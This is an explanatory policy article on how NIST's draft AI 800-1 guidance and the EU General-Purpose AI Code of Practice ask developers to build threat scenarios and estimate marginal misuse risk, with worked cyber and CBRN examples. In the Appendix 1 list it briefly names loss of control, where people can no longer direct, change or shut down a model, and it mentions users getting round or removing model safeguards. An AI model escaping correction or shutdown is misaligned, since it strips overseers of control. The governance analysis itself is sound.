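| Appendices on chemistry and biology, and on cyberattacks | No | Yes |

The chain of tasks is the biggest improvement. The first draft already warned that attacks may require physical infrastructure and other things a model can't provide, but NIST left that warning out of the contents of a profile. The new glossary entry describes the malicious task in almost the same words as the first draft, so it may be left over from that draft.

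The new order lets a developer concentrate on threats its model might plausibly assist. The old order started from attackers, which may lead a developer to think of a capability that a forecast would miss. A careful developer will probably go back and forth between the two.

The first draft asked developers to describe the internal and external experts who helped write the profiles. The second no longer lists this among the documents for Practice 1.2, although NIST still suggests that developers publish how they chose their expert panels for chemistry and biology. For a cyber profile, a reader may not learn whether the author had any experience investigating intrusions. The first draft also told developers to set a risk threshold for each profile. The second replaced this with looser references to the organisation's risk tolerance.

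NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked for objectives that follow a model's life from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The new order in the first objective fits that request, although NIST doesn't say who prompted the change or list it among its key updates. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft does pay more attention to marginal risk and to developers who publish their weights.

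### Should a threat profile include accidents?

The draft defines misuse as deliberate, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. But one sentence in Appendix D says organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment on the draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), otherwise praises the appendix but asks NIST to make this point much more prominent in the advice on threat profiles.

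The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects well-intentioned accidents to make up a significant share of cases, because far more people use models for good purposes than for bad ones and well-meaning researchers have done risky laboratory work before. For example, a model might give a researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The centre also worries that if a developer's red team seems to have found a dangerous capability, the company may feel pressure to confirm it with a dangerous experiment.

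The concern about experiments is convincing, and NIST could address it without changing its definition of misuse. The argument from numbers is weaker. It makes frequent accidents plausible, but the centre doesn't estimate how many there would be or how severe they would be compared with a deliberate attack.

Separating accidents from misuse also makes practical sense. Much of a threat profile doesn't apply to an accident, because the researcher has no harmful motive and isn't trying to get round the safeguards. Identity checks may stop a criminal but will let through a qualified chemist, who may need only a clear warning that wouldn't stop a criminal. The draft leaves accidents to a footnote and one optional sentence, which makes them too easy to forget. The best solution is probably for the developer to draw up a separate list of accident scenarios at the same time as the threat profiles,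 using the same capability forecast.

### Is there a final version?

NIST has apparently never published one. The draft did not lose its whole legal basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, because NIST also cites a statute, the National AI Initiative Act.

Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry on the draft, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists nothing after comments closed in March 2025. Werner (2024) still called the document a draft in a note added to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* in March 2026. That is weak evidence that it remained one, since the note describes the position as of August 2025. Developers can still use the draft, but they have to choose which of its two definitions of a threat profile to follow.

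## How does NIST's draft turn a threat profile into a risk estimate?

A threat profile describes how a harm could happen. In Practice 1.3 of the draft, NIST asks the developer to estimate, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two, so an unlikely but catastrophic harm can be a greater risk than a common but minor one. The developer can use numbers, verbal ratings such as "low" and "high", or both.

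The estimate covers only marginal risk, so the developer has to consider what attackers can already do with other tools, including existing AI models. The developer also has to consider how many people might want to cause the harm, what physical obstacles they would meet, and how well society could defend itself, and is unlikely to know much of this on its own.

NIST asks for two documents, a risk assessment for each profile and a comparison of past predictions with the actual impact of the proxy models. The comparison is more valuable because it shows how well the developer estimates risk. But NIST asks for it only where it is relevant and the information is accessible, and a company that never recorded its predictions can't make the comparison.

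### Ranking chemical and biological scenarios

There have been few chemical or biological attacks, which makes a baseline hard to estimate. For these weapons, Appendix D suggests choosing scenarios with different scales of harm and ranking them by three factors:

- severity, meaning how much harm a successful attack would do;
- counterfactual effect, meaning how much the model adds to what the actor could do without it;
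- the likelihood that models will enable the actor to overcome a particular barrier within the period of the assessment.

For example, a professional virologist and a lone beginner might both want to release the same known pathogen. The severity is the same, but the counterfactual effect is small for the virologist, who may well succeed without help, and potentially large for the beginner. On the third factor, a model is more likely to help the beginner with a laboratory procedure than with getting specialised equipment.

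NIST's draft gives no rule for combining the factors, though it suggests that developers record the weight they give to each. If a developer adds the scores, a terrible scenario can rank high even when the model contributes nothing to it. Multiplying the scores removes such scenarios, which fits the idea of marginal risk better.

The third factor is the likelihood that a model helps, not the likelihood that anyone attacks. NIST expects government agencies to help estimate the likelihood of an attack. For the rest, it suggests structured methods such as a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, learn what the others think, and revise their own.

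### Scaling up a baseline of cyberattacks

Because cyberattacks are already common, NIST suggests in Appendix E using the current cost of a category of attack, such as ransomware, as a baseline. The figure should include the cost of defences and indirect losses, such as revenue lost while systems are down. Harm to privacy or national security has no obvious price, so a developer can use what companies or governments pay to prevent it, or a measure other than money.

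The developer then estimates how the model would change the attackers' output. In NIST's example, a model fully automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's operating time. An attack that used to take 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can carry out 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, it becomes 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

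The same formula gives much larger results as the automated share grows. Automating half the work doubles the number of attacks, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. An error of five percentage points barely changes the estimate at 20%, but at 90% it can double it, since automating 95% multiplies the attacks by twenty.

NIST's example covers only automation. The table adds invented figures for a higher success rate (attainment) and more attackers (accessibility).

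| Effect of the model | Before | After | Harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 100 hours per attack | 80 hours | 1.25 |
| Attainment | 10% of attacks succeed | 12% | 1.2 |
| Accessibility | 100 attackers | 150 | 1.5 |
| All three | | | 2.25 |

Harm rises to 2.25 times the baseline, so the model adds 1.25 times the baseline. If the attacks cost $100 million a year before, the model adds $125 million a year. Taken separately, the three effects would add only 0.25, 0.2 and 0.5 times the baseline, or 0.95 in total. The combined figure is higher because the new attackers also work faster and succeed more often. A developer who assesses each capability separately and adds up the results will underestimate the risk.

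NIST doubts that harm rises in proportion. It may rise by less if attackers have already hit the easiest targets, since each additional one is harder to break into, or by more if cheaper attacks attract more attackers. NIST advises developers to work out the direction of such effects and correct for them, or to use a model that includes them.

The effects in the table are unlikely to be independent either. People who start attacking only because a model makes it easy will probably be less skilled. If the 50 newcomers succeed 6% of the time instead of 12%, total harm is 1.875 times the baseline, and the added harm falls from 1.25 to 0.875 times the baseline. Automation may also contribute less than the table implies if it saves time on a task that isn't a bottleneck, such as the hospital ransomware gang's choice of victim.

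### Rare, severe events

For rare, severe events, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. Scaling up a baseline doesn't work for an attack that has never happened, because its recorded cost is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion, and a model raises its probability from 1% to 1.5% a year. The marginal risk is the 0.5-percentage-point increase times $10 billion, or $50 million a year. The developer would get the same answer by applying the 50% rise in probability to a baseline risk of $100 million a year, but it couldn't have found that baseline in crime statistics. It has to rely on experts and case studies of past attacks, and the experts may disagree widely. If their estimates of the increase range from 0.05 to 2 percentage points, the marginal risk could be anywhere from $5 million to $200 million a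 year.

An average of $50 million a year also doesn't show that the loss would be nothing in most years and $10 billion in one. A developer might accept an extra $50 million a year in ordinary fraud but not the risk of a single $10 billion loss. Later in the draft, NIST partly addresses this by suggesting a margin of safety, which should be larger when a risk is more severe or less certain.

### How the estimate and the tests affect each other

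In Practice 4.1, NIST asks developers to test the capabilities that the risk assessment identified. They can start with cheap automated tests, which may show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are worrying or inconclusive, developers should move on to more precise and expensive tests.

The estimate can help a developer decide which expensive test to run. In the table, the rise in the number of attackers adds the most harm, so the first thing to test is whether beginners can carry out the attack with the model's help. The developer can then use test results to update the estimate. If a realistic trial found that the model saves 10% of an attacker's time instead of 20%, the automation factor would fall from 1.25 to 1.11, and total harm from 2.25 to 2.0 times the baseline.

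A laboratory test can show that beginners are able to carry out an attack, but not how many of them would want to, so it can't show that the number of attackers will rise by half.

Small effects are also hard to detect. NIST says uplift studies should have enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to cause concern. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 3,800 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 12%. That many attempts is feasible for phishing emails but not for laboratory work. A study of 30 volunteers that found no significant uplift would therefore not justify removing the attainment factor from the table.

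How much a test result can change the estimate also depends on how closely the test resembles the real attack. Appendix C lists five kinds of test. The last column is partly inferred from NIST's descriptions.

| Test | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised break-in to a real computer system | A direct estimate of what the model could do |
| Safe substitute | Making a harmless agent that is similar to a dangerous one | Almost the same, if experts confirm the similarity |
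| One step of the attack | A particularly hard laboratory step | Failure suggests the model would fail at the whole attack; success says little about the other steps |
| Similar skills | Ordinary research use in a biology laboratory | A rough upper limit |
| Easier task | Finding flaws in a few lines of code | Failure is reassuring; success proves little |

The cheaper tests are therefore most useful for lowering an estimate. They are becoming less useful for this, because NIST had observed by January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on the easier tasks in chemistry and biology. A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance, and NIST tells testers to allow for attackers who have more time and money than they do.

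### Putting numbers on nine kinds of cyberattack

Few companies seem to make estimates of this kind. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, but many of these frameworks didn't explicitly link a model's capabilities to real-world impact. (The EU's Code of Practice, unlike NIST's draft, commits its signatories to estimating risk.)

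In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap by estimating the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They used four factors for each kind: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage per successful attack. The first three match the three rows of the attacker table above. The fourth accounts for a possibility that NIST's example leaves out, that a model lets criminals attack larger or better-defended victims.

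The team first estimated the damage attackers would cause with little or no use of AI. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that this baseline relied heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. The researchers then converted AI test scores into changes in the four factors. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts did this in a Delphi study, with a discussion between two rounds of estimates. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the team had language models stand in for the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. Finally, a computer simulation drew random values from each estimator's range to produce a distribution of total damage.

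Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. The estimates rose significantly further when they assumed a system that could reliably do every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the two test sets they used. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. AI helped most at the stages of an attack where the attacker gets in, runs malicious code, and does the final damage.

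These results are organised expert opinion, not measurements of crime. The weakest step is estimating real attacks from test scores, because hacking puzzles like those in Cybench are much simpler than real systems. The simulated experts were often more conservative and less uncertain than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or attacks, than for the chance of success, and they varied more as the test tasks got harder. So the experts were least sure about the most capable models and about the factors that laboratory tests reveal least about.

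### Is marginal risk the right measure?

All these estimates depend on comparison with a baseline. The main argument for marginal risk, as in the phishing example, is that restricting a model protects nobody if the harm would have happened anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that the comparison should account for existing defences, since a filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. The comparison can also show where defences will fail. For example, AI-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm the police.

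There are also practical arguments for using marginal risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls it a generally sensible approach and points out that it is usually easier to measure than total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it to help decide which dangers a company's safety framework should cover.

But supporters disagree on the baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether models add to the known risks of earlier technologies, such as search engines. NIST's baseline includes existing AI models, so a new model that helps criminals exactly as much as last year's adds no risk, even if it would add a lot by the California report's standard.

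Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers also compare their models with human performance, their own previous model, or competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviews company policies, found that developers don't always say which comparison they use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed across the industry, as in the phishing example. If every new model adds 10% to the harm that was possible before it, the possible harm more than doubles after eight models, even though each developer may consider its own 10% acceptable.

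A weakness of NIST's draft is that Appendix E starts from the current cost of attacks, which will increasingly include the cost of attacks that earlier models made possible. NIST asks developers to update their estimates when circumstances change, but it doesn't ask them to keep a fixed year for comparison.

Competition can make the problem worse. GovAI reports that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. This is reasonable for one company, because its protections may no longer achieve much. But if several companies have this rule, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

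A blunter critic, in the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, objects to making marginal risk an official standard because it excuses unacceptable risks. A commenter replied that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The critic answered with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, but if the other two go ahead regardless, the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The 80% is extreme, but the example shows how several developers can each find their own contribution small while together they make a disaster almost certain.

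These criticisms apply mainly to the moving baseline. Comparing a model with existing ones is still the right way to decide whether withholding it would protect anyone, but measuring how dangerous AI has become overall requires a fixed baseline from before the technology spread. Developers could report both with little extra work. They would still need to decide how much risk is too much, because NIST sets no numerical limit. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

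Any baseline also goes out of date, especially for models with published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model which only repeats cheap, available capabilities adds little risk. But a comparison at release isn't enough, because users may later get around the model's protections or remove them by further training. The framework therefore proposes deciding in advance which events should trigger a new comparison.

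The responses to NIST's consultations contribute little to this dispute. The AI Alliance doesn't say in its announcement whether its recommendations dealt with marginal risk. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on the first draft, the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to deal separately with open models, closed models, and misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. It also asked for a way to report incidents after release, which would help developers check their predictions.

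The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, makes two requests in its response to the second draft that would improve the estimates, although it doesn't discuss marginal risk. It wants developers to consult social scientists, who are better placed than engineers to study how attackers are likely to behave, and so to judge how many people would use a new capability. It also wants independent experts involved throughout, because employees have an interest in the result. Independence is especially important in choosing the baseline, since a developer can make the same model look much safer by comparing it with a competitor's latest release instead of a search engine.

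## What does the EU Code of Practice require as risk modelling?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers for much the same work as NIST's draft. Developers list a model's risks, describe how each might lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. No regulator enforces NIST's draft, but companies that sign the Code also promise to send their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models.

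The Code's requirements for risk modelling are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of its three chapters, published in July 2025. The chapter's glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways through which a systemic risk" from a model "might materialise". It gives "threat modelling" as a common synonym, but the chapter does not use that term because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

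### Who has to follow it

Signing is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon be too low, since some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

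By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter briefing *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Some of them probably don't build models advanced enough for this chapter to apply. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Refusing to sign doesn't free a company from Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Publishing the model under an open licence doesn't either, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Article 55 imposes four duties:

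- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The second duty in Article 55 implies some account of how harm could come about, though the article doesn't mention threat models or scenarios. The chapter sets out one way to produce that account.

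Lawyers disagree about the legal value of signing the Code. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* says signatories should be presumed to comply with the law. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says following the Code does not guarantee compliance. The second reading is safer, because the Act reserves the presumption for companies that follow a European harmonised standard. A signatory can still rely on the chapter to show how it complies. UGGC Avocats expects the Commission to be stricter with companies that haven't signed.

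The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting about nine months before the Code was published. They revised it over several drafts, using comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, focused on simplifying the structure, clarifying the text and adding essential details. The experts later wrote that the final chapter had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but they considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. They wanted the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to keep adding guidance. Companies need that guidance most for risk modelling, because the final text has very little detail on what a good risk model contains.

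### From a list of risks to a decision

A company has to complete the steps in the table at least once before it puts a model on the EU market. The steps can overlap, and the company may have to return to an earlier step because of a later result.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Identify risks | Broad types of risk, general research, data on this model and similar ones, past incidents, official advice | A list of systemic risks, which always includes four named in the chapter |
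| 2.2 Write scenarios | The list of risks | Descriptions of how each risk might lead to harm |
| 3.1 Gather model-independent information | Literature, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts, interviews | Evidence that doesn't depend on one particular model |
| 3.2 Evaluate the model | The model and the evidence from 3.1 | Test results on what the model can do and tends to do |
| 3.3 Model the risk | The scenarios and the information from the other steps | Pathways from the model to the harm |
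| 3.4 Estimate the risk | The pathways, test results and incident reports | The probability and severity of harm |
| 4.1 Decide whether the risk is acceptable | All of the above, the company's risk tiers and a safety margin | A decision, with reasons |

Four risks are always on the list. To find others, the company starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The phishing group's emails would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, because far weaker models can also write them.

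Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the company. The glossary adds only that these are scenarios in which a systemic risk might materialise. Neither passage requires a scenario to specify an attacker or a chain of tasks.

Other parts of the chapter, however, work well only if the scenarios are specific. Testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the misuse actors in the scenario could, for instance by giving it the same tools. If the scenario mentions no actor, the testers can't know whose skill to match. The chapter also lets a company skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To claim this, the company must foresee no materially different scenario for the new model, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks,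 apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Vague scenarios make the first requirement easier to meet, since almost any new attack would fit "criminals use the model for hacking". The benchmark requirement limits the scope for abuse, but the AI Office should still read the scenarios closely before it accepts such a claim.

In the next two steps, the company gathers evidence. It first collects model-independent information, which includes anything it can learn without testing its own model, such as how often criminals have attacked hospitals or what competitors' models can do. It must then evaluate the model with both open-ended and fixed tests, and the chapter suggests giving the evaluation team at least 20 business days for most risks. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The chapter doesn't require outsiders to check the scenarios, apart from a general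 provision for external assurance where appropriate, although even a well-run test can be irrelevant if it is based on the wrong scenario.

Measure 3.3 covers the risk modelling itself. The company must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on its scenarios, and take into account the information it has gathered. The chapter gives no example of a risk model and doesn't list acceptable methods. It does give examples for the next step, estimating the risk. However detailed the model, the estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or ranges of percentages and euros.

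Unlike NIST, the EU chapter doesn't limit the estimate to marginal risk. Other models still matter in the identification step, because a risk that weak models also pose isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

In the last step, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users might get round. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

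The chapter sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't require the tiers to include the probability and severity from the previous step, though the company has to consider them when it decides. The link between a tier, such as a test score, and an amount of harm therefore depends mostly on the company's own justification.

### Attackers in Appendix 1

Appendix 1 names the four risks that every signatory must assess.

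- CBRN weapons and materials: the model enables attacks or accidents.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. This risk doesn't require a human attacker.

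For CBRN and cyber offence, the appendix specifies two effects: the model might significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increase the impact they can achieve. The first mostly concerns beginners and the second mostly capable groups, so a company that writes scenarios only about beginners has covered half of the definition. Like Executive Order 14110, the appendix does not specify the baseline for a "significant" change.

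The CBRN entry goes further than NIST's draft by including accidents, so a signatory should write at least one accident scenario as well.

The appendix then lists 37 possible sources of risk for the company to consider when it decides what belongs on its list. Most are capabilities or tendencies of the model. Only one, the balance between offence and defence, mentions malicious actors, and it includes their "number, capacity, and motivation". These three factors have to be considered together. Suppose 200 groups want to attack hospitals and 10 of them have the skill. A model that gives the skill to half of the others raises the number of capable groups to 105, while a model that helps only groups that already have it leaves the number at 10. If only 12 groups wanted to attack and 10 of them had the skill, the first model would add one.

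Several other risk sources are relevant to misuse but don't refer to the attacker. They include how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards or steal its weights, how the company releases the model, and how vulnerable the likely targets are.

The chapter describes one kind of attacker precisely, in its rules on protecting the model from theft. The company's defences must take account of a non-state group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A security team can plan and test against that description. If the chapter described a few misuse actors as precisely, the AI Office could compare companies' scenarios much more easily.

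### A scenario and a tier for attacks on hospitals

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published an example of the framework document that signatories must write. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presents the policies of a hypothetical developer, including risk tiers and the safeguards for each. The table below uses one of these tiers, and the rest of the table is an invented case of ransomware gangs attacking hospitals.

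| Measure | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | Cyber offence, one of the four named risks |
| 2.2 | Thirty ransomware gangs, most of them without a network expert, buy ordinary access to the model. Within a month they lock the systems of 25 hospitals in one country, and the remaining hospitals can't take all the ambulances. |
| 3.1 | Police and insurance records of past attacks, interviews with investigators, and a review of what downloadable models can already do |
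| 3.2 | Tests in a simulated hospital network, first with beginners using the model and then with the model working alone, using tools that a gang could buy |
| 3.3 | The gang buys a password, explores the network, takes control of important systems and locks them. The model helps mainly with the second and third tasks. Total harm depends on the number of gangs, attacks per gang, success rate and damage per attack. |
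| 3.4 | Without safeguards, a 1–3% chance in the first year of €200–600 million in damage, as well as deaths |
| 4.1 | The model reaches METR's first cyber tier but not the second. The developer releases it with the safeguards for the first tier and explains why these make the risk acceptable. |

The figures in the estimate imply an average loss of between €2 million and €18 million a year. An estimate of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" would also be acceptable under the chapter, but it would give the AI Office much less information.

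A model reaches METR's first cyber tier if, given a good set-up, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier raises this to 40 hours. At the first tier, the developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking capabilities, monitors for criminal use, trains the model to refuse, and filters its inputs and outputs. It also protects the weights against most thieves. At the second tier, METR adds measures such as background checks, limits on use, and protection against theft by sophisticated states.

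METR's August version had only the first of these tiers. The chapter requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model had already reached the first would have needed another. METR added the second in November.

Anthropic has already restricted access in this way, limiting its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

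The hospital scenario also shows a problem with the first tier. The expert in the earlier ransomware example needed two weeks, or about 80 working hours, to take over a network. Suppose her work divides into ten eight-hour pieces, and the model succeeds at each piece half the time. If the model works alone and has one try at each piece, it completes all ten in about one attempt in a thousand (0.5<sup>10</sup>). But if the expert steps in whenever the model fails, she does only five pieces on average, which takes her 40 hours. The gang can then attack twice as many hospitals, provided that her time is the only limit and the model's failures don't alert anyone or take up any more of her time.

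The same test result therefore means very little danger in one version of the scenario and twice the harm in the other. METR's tiers cover models that carry out attacks autonomously, and METR suggests developers may want to add tiers for how much a model helps human attackers. In its November version, METR also says a risk may need several tiers to cover all relevant scenarios, such as help for novices and help for experts. For the hospitals, the developer should add a tier based on how much of an expert's time the model saves.

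METR's weapons tier is closer to a threat model. An AI model reaches this tier if its guidance would significantly increase non-experts' chances of developing, acquiring or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To measure this, METR compares the model's scores on biology tests with those of three models whose developers had already taken precautions because the models might have crossed a similar threshold. This method is practical, but it depends on those developers having had good reasons for their precautions.

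The weapons tier leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons, because attackers would find it extremely hard to get the material. Both reasons are sensible, but the chapter names all four kinds of weapon, so a signatory that copied the tier should at least write down why radiological and nuclear weapons need no tier of their own.

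### What the AI Office receives

A signatory sends the AI Office its framework, with the tiers and the rules for using them, within five business days of approving it internally. For each model, it also sends a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may let it delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version. The report must include:

- how the company identified the risks, and its assumptions about how people would use the model;
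- the results of the risk modelling, and the estimates;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers get the most they can out of the model;
- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- a detailed justification for why the risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

The AI Office should be able to expect the report to include the scenarios, even though the list doesn't mention them separately. The company has to add any information relevant to understanding its results, and nobody could understand the results of risk modelling without the scenarios behind them.

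The conditions in the last item are especially useful because they commit the company in advance. The hospital developer might write that its reasoning fails if police find gangs using the model to take over networks. If that happened, it would have to update the report. Even if no condition is met, the company normally has to send an update every six months for its most capable models.

After a serious incident, the company reports the chain of events, the harm and the model's role. It has two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms. A later report covers the causes, including any safeguards that failed. The AI Office can then check whether the company's scenarios included anything similar.

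The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Is "state of the art" a useful standard when risk models are poor?

The chapter's glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time. So a signatory can't defend a risk model just by showing that its competitors use the same methods. But the best work in a young field may be poor, so a company could follow the chapter faithfully and still know little about the risk.

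There is good evidence that many risk models are poor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) examined companies' public frameworks and found that Meta had identified one or two threat scenarios for each harmful outcome but withheld the details of how someone could carry them out. xAI had set numerical thresholds for malicious use but had not tied them to any particular threat scenario or safeguard. Companies may have better analyses that they don't publish.

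Research is ahead of these frameworks but also has serious limits. Murray and colleagues, for example, warn about their own cyberattack figures. METR says it doesn't believe its own example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The example's August version leaves the harmful manipulation tier blank for developers to fill in. Signatories must fill it in, because the chapter requires measurable tiers for all four named risks, including manipulation.

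The best argument for requiring state-of-the-art methods is that the duty becomes stricter as research improves, while a fixed list of approved methods would soon be out of date. In the meantime, the chapter includes safeguards against weak methods. The safety margin has to allow for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The company must be ready to justify its choice of method to the AI Office. The recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data.

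Experts at a 2025 meeting on risk tiers, held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reached a similar compromise. They favoured quantitative modelling, as used in nuclear safety and aviation, because it estimates how much harm to expect and how much a safeguard reduces it. Where quantitative modelling doesn't work, they recommended systematic qualitative modelling. The initiative acknowledged that a complete "gold standard" would need further work.

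The reply is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for manipulation. For cyberattacks, the AI Office can compare a company's work with published methods, and a threshold that isn't based on a scenario would fail Measure 3.3 however weak the field is. For manipulation, a company may have to invent both the tier and the method, and the AI Office has little basis for rejecting either. A safety margin doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell how large it should be if the estimate is mostly a guess.

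The AI Office could help by publishing worked examples of risk models it considers adequate, including one for manipulation. These examples might also influence developers outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may help shape global expectations of advanced AI developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

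In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information on how models are actually used could complement tests before release. Such information would be valuable for a threat model. For example, the hospital developer might learn that gangs were using its model to break into networks, when it had expected them to buy passwords instead.

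At the same meeting, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office also said that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These clauses, which appear in some companies' frameworks, let a company weaken its protections in response to a competitor. Limiting them is sensible, but it's unclear how firmly the AI Office could enforce the limit, since the chapter doesn't mention these clauses and the taskforce's reports are not law.

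The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the chapter's rules on who within a company oversees, manages, monitors and checks the handling of systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. There seems to be no comparable guide to risk modelling, even though Measure 3.3 is much shorter and leaves more to interpretation.

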